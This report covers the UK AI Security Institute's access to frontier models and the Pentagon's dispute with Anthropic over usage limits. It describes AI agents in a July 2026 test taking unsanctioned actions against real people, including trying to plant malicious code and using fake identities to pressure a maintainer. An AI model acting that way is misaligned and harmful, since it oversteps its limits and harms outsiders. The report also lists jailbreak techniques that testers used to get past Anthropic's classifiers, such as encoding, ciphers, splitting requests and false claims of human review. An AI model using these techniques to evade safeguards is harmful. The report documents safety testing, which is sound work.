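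Ministers can change AISI's purpose without passing a law. They did so in February 2025, when they replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Fortune (2025) that this could leave a range of harms unaddressed. Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun* interpreted the change mainly as an attempt to please Donald Trump, but welcomed the narrower focus on catastrophic risks.

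AISI also has very close ties to the Prime Minister. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung then became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. These ties probably help test results reach the top of government quickly. But someone who helps run the tests may also have helped make a policy that the results could undermine.

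The government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts its total government backing at £360 million. The £240 million and £360 million figures presumably cover several years.

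By May 2024 AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and had recruited some of its leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Staff like these can easily find work elsewhere. Raconteur reported that when the government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, its chairman, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations.

### Why developers give it access

Like its American counterpart, AISI can provide developers with testers who have access to secret information, and it does not sell models or issue fines. According to CEPA, it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and publishes methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform.

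Developers may also benefit when AISI confirms that their models are as capable as they claim. In April 2026 AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos Preview for safety testing. It published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and security experts cited them widely. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

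The government is also discreet about which companies cooperate. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. The AI minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on the models it tests (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*). Companies probably like this, but it means that a company could refuse access without facing even public embarrassment.

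### The memorandum with Google DeepMind

In December 2025, the technology secretary and Google DeepMind's chief executive signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), which runs for 36 months. The table lists its main terms on security.

| What the two sides agreed | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| AISI gets "priority technical access" to frontier models | Whether access comes before release, and how long before; whether AISI gets weights or a version without safeguards |
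| They will exchange more technical information on capabilities, economic effects and security risks | How much Google DeepMind will reveal, and what AISI may publish |
| They will do joint research on safety, security and resilience | Who chooses the subjects |

The memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, so Google DeepMind could supply a model only one day before its launch, or stop supplying models.

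The memorandum has three main sections, on security, public services and science. Google DeepMind may lend engineering expertise to departments and will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer with Google Cloud. It will try to develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum, and it will give British scientists priority access to its research tools. Google DeepMind stands to gain from much of this, because a department that tries Gemini may later buy it.

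The two sides anticipated this problem. Taking part in the memorandum is not supposed to help or hurt Google DeepMind in any competition for public contracts, and neither side intends to create an organisational conflict of interest in a future purchase. These terms sensibly protect rival suppliers, but they cover only purchases. A minister who wants Gemini in schools could still hope that AISI won't publish an embarrassing finding about Gemini.

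The promise of neutrality also limits the government's leverage. If cooperating with AISI doesn't help a company win contracts, withdrawing presumably doesn't hurt its chances. The government could avoid this limit by requiring every bidder for certain contracts to submit its model to AISI.

### Companies as suppliers, investors and subjects of tests

The UK government announced a memorandum with Anthropic in February 2025, together with AISI's new name. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is mainly about the benefits of AI. Anthropic said the memorandum focused on using Claude to improve people's access to government information and services. The technology department later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will start by helping people find work. Anthropic says the project builds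 on the memorandum.

OpenAI signed a similar memorandum in July 2025. It covers possible investment in British data centres and a plan to share technical information with AISI. Like Google DeepMind's, it is voluntary.

These deals could make ministers reluctant to press the companies on safety. A minister who has announced an investment or a new public service wants to stay on good terms with the company, and the company knows it. But the deals also give ministers leverage. If AISI found a serious fault in Claude, the government could suspend the GOV.UK assistant, and Anthropic would lose some money and, probably more importantly, prestige. Buying from a developer therefore strengthens AISI only if ministers are willing to suspend or cancel the contract.

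People also move between government and AI companies. On 31 July 2026 officials learned that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, planned to join Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds advanced research. They agreed he could hold both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not use ARIA's information to help the company. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

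Four days after the new job became public, Clifford decided to step down as ARIA's chairman, according to the science minister (McDonald, 2026). He stayed until 6 November to allow an orderly handover, and ARIA was not to agree any partnerships with Anthropic during that time. The case concerned research funding, but AISI would face the same difficulty if one of its leaders took a job with a developer.

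### Testing Anthropic's safeguards

AISI and CAISI, the American testing centre, spent about a year testing Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", which screen conversations for attempts to get dangerous help. A jailbreak is a technique that defeats such safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of dangerous requests. The two bodies tested several versions of the classifiers, before and after release, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

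Anthropic gave the testers models with protections ranging from none to the full set. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to defeat stronger defences. They could see the classifiers' scores and use them to judge whether a change to a prompt had brought it closer to getting through. Anthropic also shared the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on what to block. During critical periods, the two sides were in contact every day.

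| What the testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| A false claim that a human had reviewed the content could get it past the classifiers | Repaired the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak hid harmful exchanges in an encoded form | Redesigned the structure of the safeguards |
| Ciphers and swapped characters could disguise a request | Improved detection of disguised content |
| Harmful text could pass if the user split it into harmless-looking pieces | Made targeted changes to the filters |
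| An automated system could turn a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one | Began using the result to improve the safeguards |

The redesign is the strongest evidence that the testing was useful, because it dealt with a whole class of attacks. However, Anthropic chose what to publish, and it did not separate AISI's findings from CAISI's or report how often the repaired classifiers still failed. AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and said that its evaluations had benefited from them.

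AISI's wider results also suggest that safeguards were improving. Its testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model but several hours for one from the next generation, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The department called this a roughly 40-fold improvement, but the testers still found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried.

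### The July 2026 cyber tests

AISI's access to models with fewer safeguards also creates risks for outsiders. In July 2026, some of the AI agents AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations, as it disclosed the following month in its *Incident Report* (2026).

To compare two simulated networks that it uses to measure hacking ability, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The agents had access to the open internet, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters to find out the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions that AISI had not sanctioned. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no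 resulting harm.

Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. These rates are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. Some agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In several runs, faulty instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within the agent's intended scope.

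The activity began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI acknowledged that it had no dedicated live monitoring for the test and had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone.

If the code had damaged someone's system, the victim would probably have sued for negligence. The claim would have been against the department, because AISI is not a separate legal person. The victim would have had to show that the harm was foreseeable and that AISI had not taken reasonable care, and AISI's own list of mistakes would have helped the victim. AISI could have answered that other testers commonly used the same settings and that it had never seen a model target real people like this. That answer will be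 much weaker if a similar incident happens again, because every tester now knows about the risk. Criminal liability seems less likely, because British computer misuse offences generally depend on a person's knowledge, intent or recklessness.

The developers' share of the responsibility is also unclear, because they let AISI switch off the filters on terms that are not public. An access agreement could settle who pays for damage, who can stop a test, and how quickly the tester must notify the people affected.

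AISI contacted the affected parties and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit evaluator. It also tightened its rules on internet access and began adding live monitoring. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told The Indian Express that finding such behaviour was "exactly what AISI was set up to do". That is partly fair, although AISI discovered the behaviour by accident while trying to measure hacking skill. In September, AISI studied similar behaviour in simulations and reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

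### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Narayan told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to a Financial Times report cited by TNW. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access, according to Reporter.gr.

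AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. But he pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and wrote that it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Missing a small update to a model that AISI already knows may not matter much, but AISI would have to test the update to be sure that it was small.

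On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appeared in Business Standard.

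The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had already finished with that model. It is unclear whether the request came before Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* treats the request as the cause, which is plausible.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name them all. He described weeks of talks with American officials and developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and the United Nations in New York, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

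AISI published results from another test of OpenAI's models on 1 December. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated attack in just over five hours, the first time AISI used the test, which had taken five months to build (The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026)).

### Access that Washington can interrupt

The September request shows how easily another government can interrupt Britain's access to American models. The White House apparently needed no new law or formal order. Developers that ignored the request would have risked angering a government that had forced two of Anthropic's models offline in June, while complying would mainly have disappointed AISI. The two governments had already agreed, in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain on technology, to advance the partnership between their testing bodies, but this did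 not prevent the request.

Google DeepMind's London headquarters would offer limited protection from similar pressure, because the company's memorandum with the British government is in the name of Google LLC, of Mountain View, California.

Even a delay can do harm. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that testing after launch comes too late for the developer to change the safeguards before release. If American agencies took the full 30 days that the June order allows and the developer then released the model to the public at once, AISI would get it no earlier than anyone else.

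Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. Both may be right, because AISI's ability makes its exclusion worse for safety but does not give Britain control over the models.

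The reversal suggests that British ministers had some influence in Washington, but they had to ask for access and may have to ask again. Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### Whether to make access compulsory

British ministers have considered a legal duty for some time. According to Transformer, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told The Times in February 2025 that the voluntary agreements would become compulsory and that Trump would not object. The agreements had not become compulsory by December 2026.

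Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth". A law could apply the same rules to all developers, including any that now quietly refuse testing. It could also guarantee a minimum testing period and protect AISI from losing access after it publishes unfavourable findings. Parliament could set AISI's own duties to outsiders in the same law.

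But AISI might get less help under a law than it gets now. A law could force Anthropic to hand over a model, but it could hardly make the company's engineers explain weaknesses and answer questions every day. A developer facing a regulator would also have more reason to involve its lawyers. And the law would have to specify what AISI tests, which eWeek notes could be only the base model or an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. The July incident suggests that these additions matter a great deal.

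Britain would also need a way to enforce a testing duty on foreign companies. Suppose a developer earns £500 million a year in Britain, and compulsory testing would delay £20 million of sales. It would accept the test rather than leave the British market. But if the American government told it not to comply, and disobeying would lose it £2 billion of federal work, it would give up its British sales.

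A narrower law could avoid some of this conflict by requiring access only before a model's release in Britain. American agencies could then test first, but British users, including those who defend networks, might get new models later than Americans.

A right of access would not oblige a developer to act on what AISI found. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that in October 2026 representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Commons committee how they would respond to a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company could pause training or deployment of a model it controlled. Anthropic's representative said the company would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence of danger. Both warned that their companies do not always control models that other companies host. The promises also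 leave each company to judge whether the evidence is convincing.

MPs have had trouble getting information themselves. The Commons business committee asked to meet AISI in July and got no confirmation for almost two months, its chairman complained (Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). On 4 December he asked Anthropic to provide, by 11 December, a confidential copy of a METR report on how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had refused to supply the unredacted version because it contained commercially sensitive information, according to Byrne (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*.

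In early December 2026 AISI's access was still voluntary. Narayan had told MPs in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan (2026)), leaving open whether it would legislate. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said he hoped for a global agreement on AI and would put the issue at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. An agreement that secured AISI's access to American models would need the US government's consent, and in September Trump had dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme".

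## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. About eight months later it declared the company a supply-chain risk to national security, a designation that restricts the use of a supplier's products in government contracts. The dispute was over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials negotiated directly with Anthropic's chief executive, without an independent intermediary, and the lead negotiator also wrote the case for the designation.

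### The July 2025 agreement

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement to build AI into the department's work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic announced it as a prototype other transaction agreement. The agreement had a ceiling of $200 million, so the Pentagon could spend much less.

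The Pentagon got Claude Gov through partners' platforms and through a prime contractor, the main supplier on a larger contract. These companies were selling a service, but the government itself negotiated what it could do with the model.

The platform companies agreed to a usage policy that Anthropic had written for Pentagon work. It was looser than the policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a person making each decision.

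For a long time, the Pentagon did not treat these bans as a danger. After vetting Anthropic for 18 months, it gave the company a top secret facility clearance while the bans were in force.

### Two bans against "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing any lawful use by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an any-lawful-use clause in every contract for AI services, which left his negotiators little obvious room for an exception.

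In his emails to the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for it and that a mistake could kill the wrong people. He defended the surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to deal with. For example, the government can lawfully buy some commercial data about people's movements. A team of analysts might use it to follow a few hundred people, whereas an AI model might follow millions.

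Amodei presented the bans on autonomous weapons and surveillance as based on Anthropic's knowledge of its product, and wrote that the company was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. But Anthropic also gave a non-technical reason, arguing that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. A more reliable model would address the objection to autonomous weapons but not the one to surveillance.

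The Pentagon held that the law and the elected government decide how the military fights, and that no supplier may hold a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans. He was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had asked a software supplier about Claude's use in a military operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

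Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argued that the military cannot count on a critical system if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses of it.

This worry is reasonable for exceptions, because a commander can hardly wait for a company to approve one. It is weaker as an objection to the bans themselves, which the Pentagon had known about from the start and could plan around. The weakness of an any-lawful-use clause is that the government's lawyers decide, at least at first, what is lawful. But Anthropic's executives are unelected, and a military that bought from ten vendors might have to follow ten sets of rules.

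### From the ultimatum to the designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that many other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it working with any federal agency. Alternatively, he might make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defence needs. It is hard to reconcile treating a company as too dangerous to use with forcing it to supply its product because national defence needs it.

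On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition.

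Hegseth posted his own order about an hour later. He told his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". That evening OpenAI announced that it had agreed terms with the Pentagon (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*).

Civilian agencies began cutting off Claude the same day. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its classifier for nuclear weapons questions, issued stop-work orders to the company.

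The Pentagon wrote its justification after Hegseth's post. Michael finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, one business day after the post, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Michael was still negotiating the next morning even though the designation had been signed. He emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

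### The two laws behind the designation

Hegseth relied on two laws, and on 9 March Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Both laws let the government exclude a supplier without the usual process for banning a contractor, but Congress defined the risk differently in each.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
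| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | The same kinds of sabotage, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

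### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's order and the § 3252 designation on 26 March. In August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She accepted throughout that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude and choose another vendor, but she objected to everything it had done beyond that.

Lin held first that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" in the same posts they used to impose the penalties. Michael had written in his memo that the risk increased as Anthropic grew more hostile in the press.

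She also held that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply, as the Fifth Amendment requires. The chance to reply mattered because the memo rested on a technical mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. By the summer, government lawyers were instead arguing that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

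Finally, Lin found that the designation did not meet the terms of § 3252. Congress had aimed the law at covert sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work. The government conceded that no statute supported his ban on all commercial activity with the company.

The government's other dealings with Anthropic also weakened its case, because they suggested that officials did not really expect sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using the model.

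### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

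In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. He reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, because this deliberately changes how the product works. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter under the 2018 law. He wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

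The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, noting that the department had kept doing business with the company through years of its public advocacy on AI safety. It held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic before giving it a hearing because the need was urgent. Hegseth could also choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of reviewing each use of Claude, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

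Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, like the words around it in the statute. She wrote that under the majority's reading, a contractor whose terms are unwelcome must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The majority has a fair textual point, since in 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where it had earlier written "adversary". But its reading of "manipulate" seems too broad, because every software company deliberately limits what its product will do. The National Law Review gives the example of an online service that can cut off a customer for not paying. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary although Congress's own words describe different threats.

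The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted, and each had some evidence for its account. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth made his threat conditional on a contract term, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view that the contract was the cause. But Trump also ordered every agency to drop Claude, and Hegseth forbade a defence contractor to buy it even for civilian work. A dispute over one department's contract does not explain these wider measures, which look much more like punishment.

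### Where the designation stands

Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the government-wide order, the ban on all commercial activity and the § 3252 designation. The § 4713 designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Contractors may still use Claude in work for other customers.

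The standard contract clause bans the use of Claude "as part of the performance of" a contract. According to the National Law Review, it is unclear whether that covers an accounting tool built on Claude that only indirectly supports the work. The publication expects some contractors to remove Anthropic's products altogether, which would have some of the same effect as the wider ban even though no one had ordered it.

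It is also unclear whether the Pentagon has finished replacing Claude. To comply with Lin's first ruling, the administration was reportedly letting staff and contractors keep using it in April, according to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*. On 25 September, more than three weeks after the 180 days had run out, Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) still described the removal as continuing.

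On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

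### The leverage in numbers

The $200 million ceiling over two years comes to at most $100 million a year. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it put its revenue at an annual rate of $14 billion. The agreement was therefore worth at most

$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

of its revenue. Anthropic could afford to lose that, and Amodei had already offered to help the Pentagon leave.

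The penalties threatened far more. Anthropic told the California court that if they took full effect, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It estimated that its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic gave no exact figure, so the table uses two possible figures.

| What Anthropic stood to lose | Amount | Share of $14 billion | Multiple of the agreement's yearly ceiling |
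|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement itself, at its ceiling | $100 million a year | 0.7% | 1 |
| Wider business, if "multiple billions" meant $2 billion | $2 billion | 14% | 20 |
| Wider business, if it meant $5 billion | $5 billion | 36% | 50 |

These shares are rough, because Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly and a company asking a court for protection has reason to predict the worst. But some damage had begun before Lin stepped in. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

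Anthropic did not give way even to the larger threat. Its leaders may have valued the two bans at more than $2 billion, or they may have expected to win in court. If they thought there was an even chance that judges would block the penalties, the expected loss on the lower estimate was $1 billion, still ten times the contract's annual value. Refusing also had some commercial benefits. According to Liang, Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the Pentagon's decision. The D.C. Circuit noted reports that Anthropic's valuation had since passed $900 billion. Lin, however, thought the company's later growth proved little because her injunction had been protecting it.

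The Pentagon's own weakness was that it could not replace Claude quickly, because Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. Six months of service at the agreement's ceiling would have cost $50 million, a trivial sum for the department, but the systems and habits that staff had built around Claude were harder to replace. American forces were also at war with Iran from 28 February. The department therefore kept using Claude even though it had officially called it a danger to its own operations.

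Six months is also fairly short. A buyer that expects a substitute by September only has to hold out until then, and OpenAI had agreed to terms on the first evening. If the Pentagon had needed three years to replace Claude, Hegseth would have had much more reason to accept the two bans.

The Pentagon's buying power probably won some concessions. In the autumn talks, before anyone threatened a penalty, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions to get Claude onto the new platform. But buying power was not enough to get the last two bans lifted, because the Pentagon's business was so small compared with Anthropic's other revenue. From 24 February the pressure came mainly from the government's power to penalise, and most of that power worked through other companies, which had to consider whether using Claude was worth risking their own defence contracts.

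Lin made a similar distinction in legal terms, holding that the government had gone beyond its power as a customer and used its power as a sovereign. The D.C. Circuit left the Pentagon with a narrower penalty, but that penalty could still be decisive against a smaller vendor. A company that earned $300 million a year, two-thirds of it from defence contractors, would probably close if it lost that $200 million, so it would have to accept whatever the Pentagon asked.

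### Why a usage policy is hard to enforce after sale

When ordinary customers use Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. In national security systems, Anthropic hands over a finished model and then cannot see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor that produces them cannot intervene. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit".

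If an intelligence unit used Claude to compile files on 200,000 Americans, Anthropic would learn of it only from an official, a contractor or a journalist. It would then have to prove a breach using evidence that is probably classified, and perhaps under a partner's contract instead of its own. Even if Anthropic succeeded, the unit would already have compiled the files.

During the war in Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. The military's targeting system, Maven, reportedly ran Claude at the time. TNW reported in June 2026 that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. If a human did make the final decision, the strike would not have broken the ban on autonomous weapons. But Anthropic could not check for itself whether the person who approved the strike had examined the target carefully or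 simply accepted a computer's suggestion.

A company can also get into trouble by asking how the government uses its model. Michael cited the executive's question about the earlier operation as one reason to distrust Anthropic, although the company did nothing to stop the use and then approved it. Other vendors may decide not to ask such questions as a result.

The main alternative is to train the model to refuse. This works even where the company cannot see how the model is used, but it is imprecise. In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of their prompts. They were using the ordinary commercial version, not one adapted for their work, and Anthropic helped to fix the problem. Military uses would be harder to judge, because the model might have no information about whether a list of telephone numbers belongs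 to Americans, or whether an officer will review a target before anyone fires.

The D.C. Circuit counted training as manipulation. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter Claude Gov after deployment, but the judges found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In practice, an update means a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before use. Those tests should reveal an open refusal, though a subtle change would be harder to find. For now, a vendor can barely police a ban that appears only in its contract, but it risks being designated a supply chain risk if it builds the ban into its model.

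### Whether an intermediary could have helped

An independent body would probably have helped most by assessing the risk. The Pentagon's own regulations assign that task to its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while negotiating with Anthropic. Someone who has spent three months failing to get a concession is badly placed to judge whether the other side is a threat. A federally funded research centre with cleared staff, or the Commerce Department's testing centre, could have asked how the company delivers its models and corrected the mistake about remote access, perhaps within days. Hegseth might still have designated Anthropic, but he would have needed a better reason.

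An intermediary might also have narrowed the disagreement over weapons, since a laboratory can test reliability. The two sides could have agreed to lift the ban for a particular weapon once Claude met a set standard, such as no more than one wrong target in 10,000 decisions. By a common statistical rule, a tester who sees no errors in *n* independent trials can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. Claude would therefore have had to make about 30,000 simulated decisions without a mistake. Running that many trials is feasible for software, although a simulation may leave out the confusion of a real battle.

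A laboratory could not have settled the argument about surveillance, because it concerns what the law ought to allow. Congress could settle it by banning the practice, and a clause allowing any lawful use would then exclude it too. The Pentagon also objected in principle to a private company setting any limits beyond the law, and better wording from a mediator could not have removed that objection.

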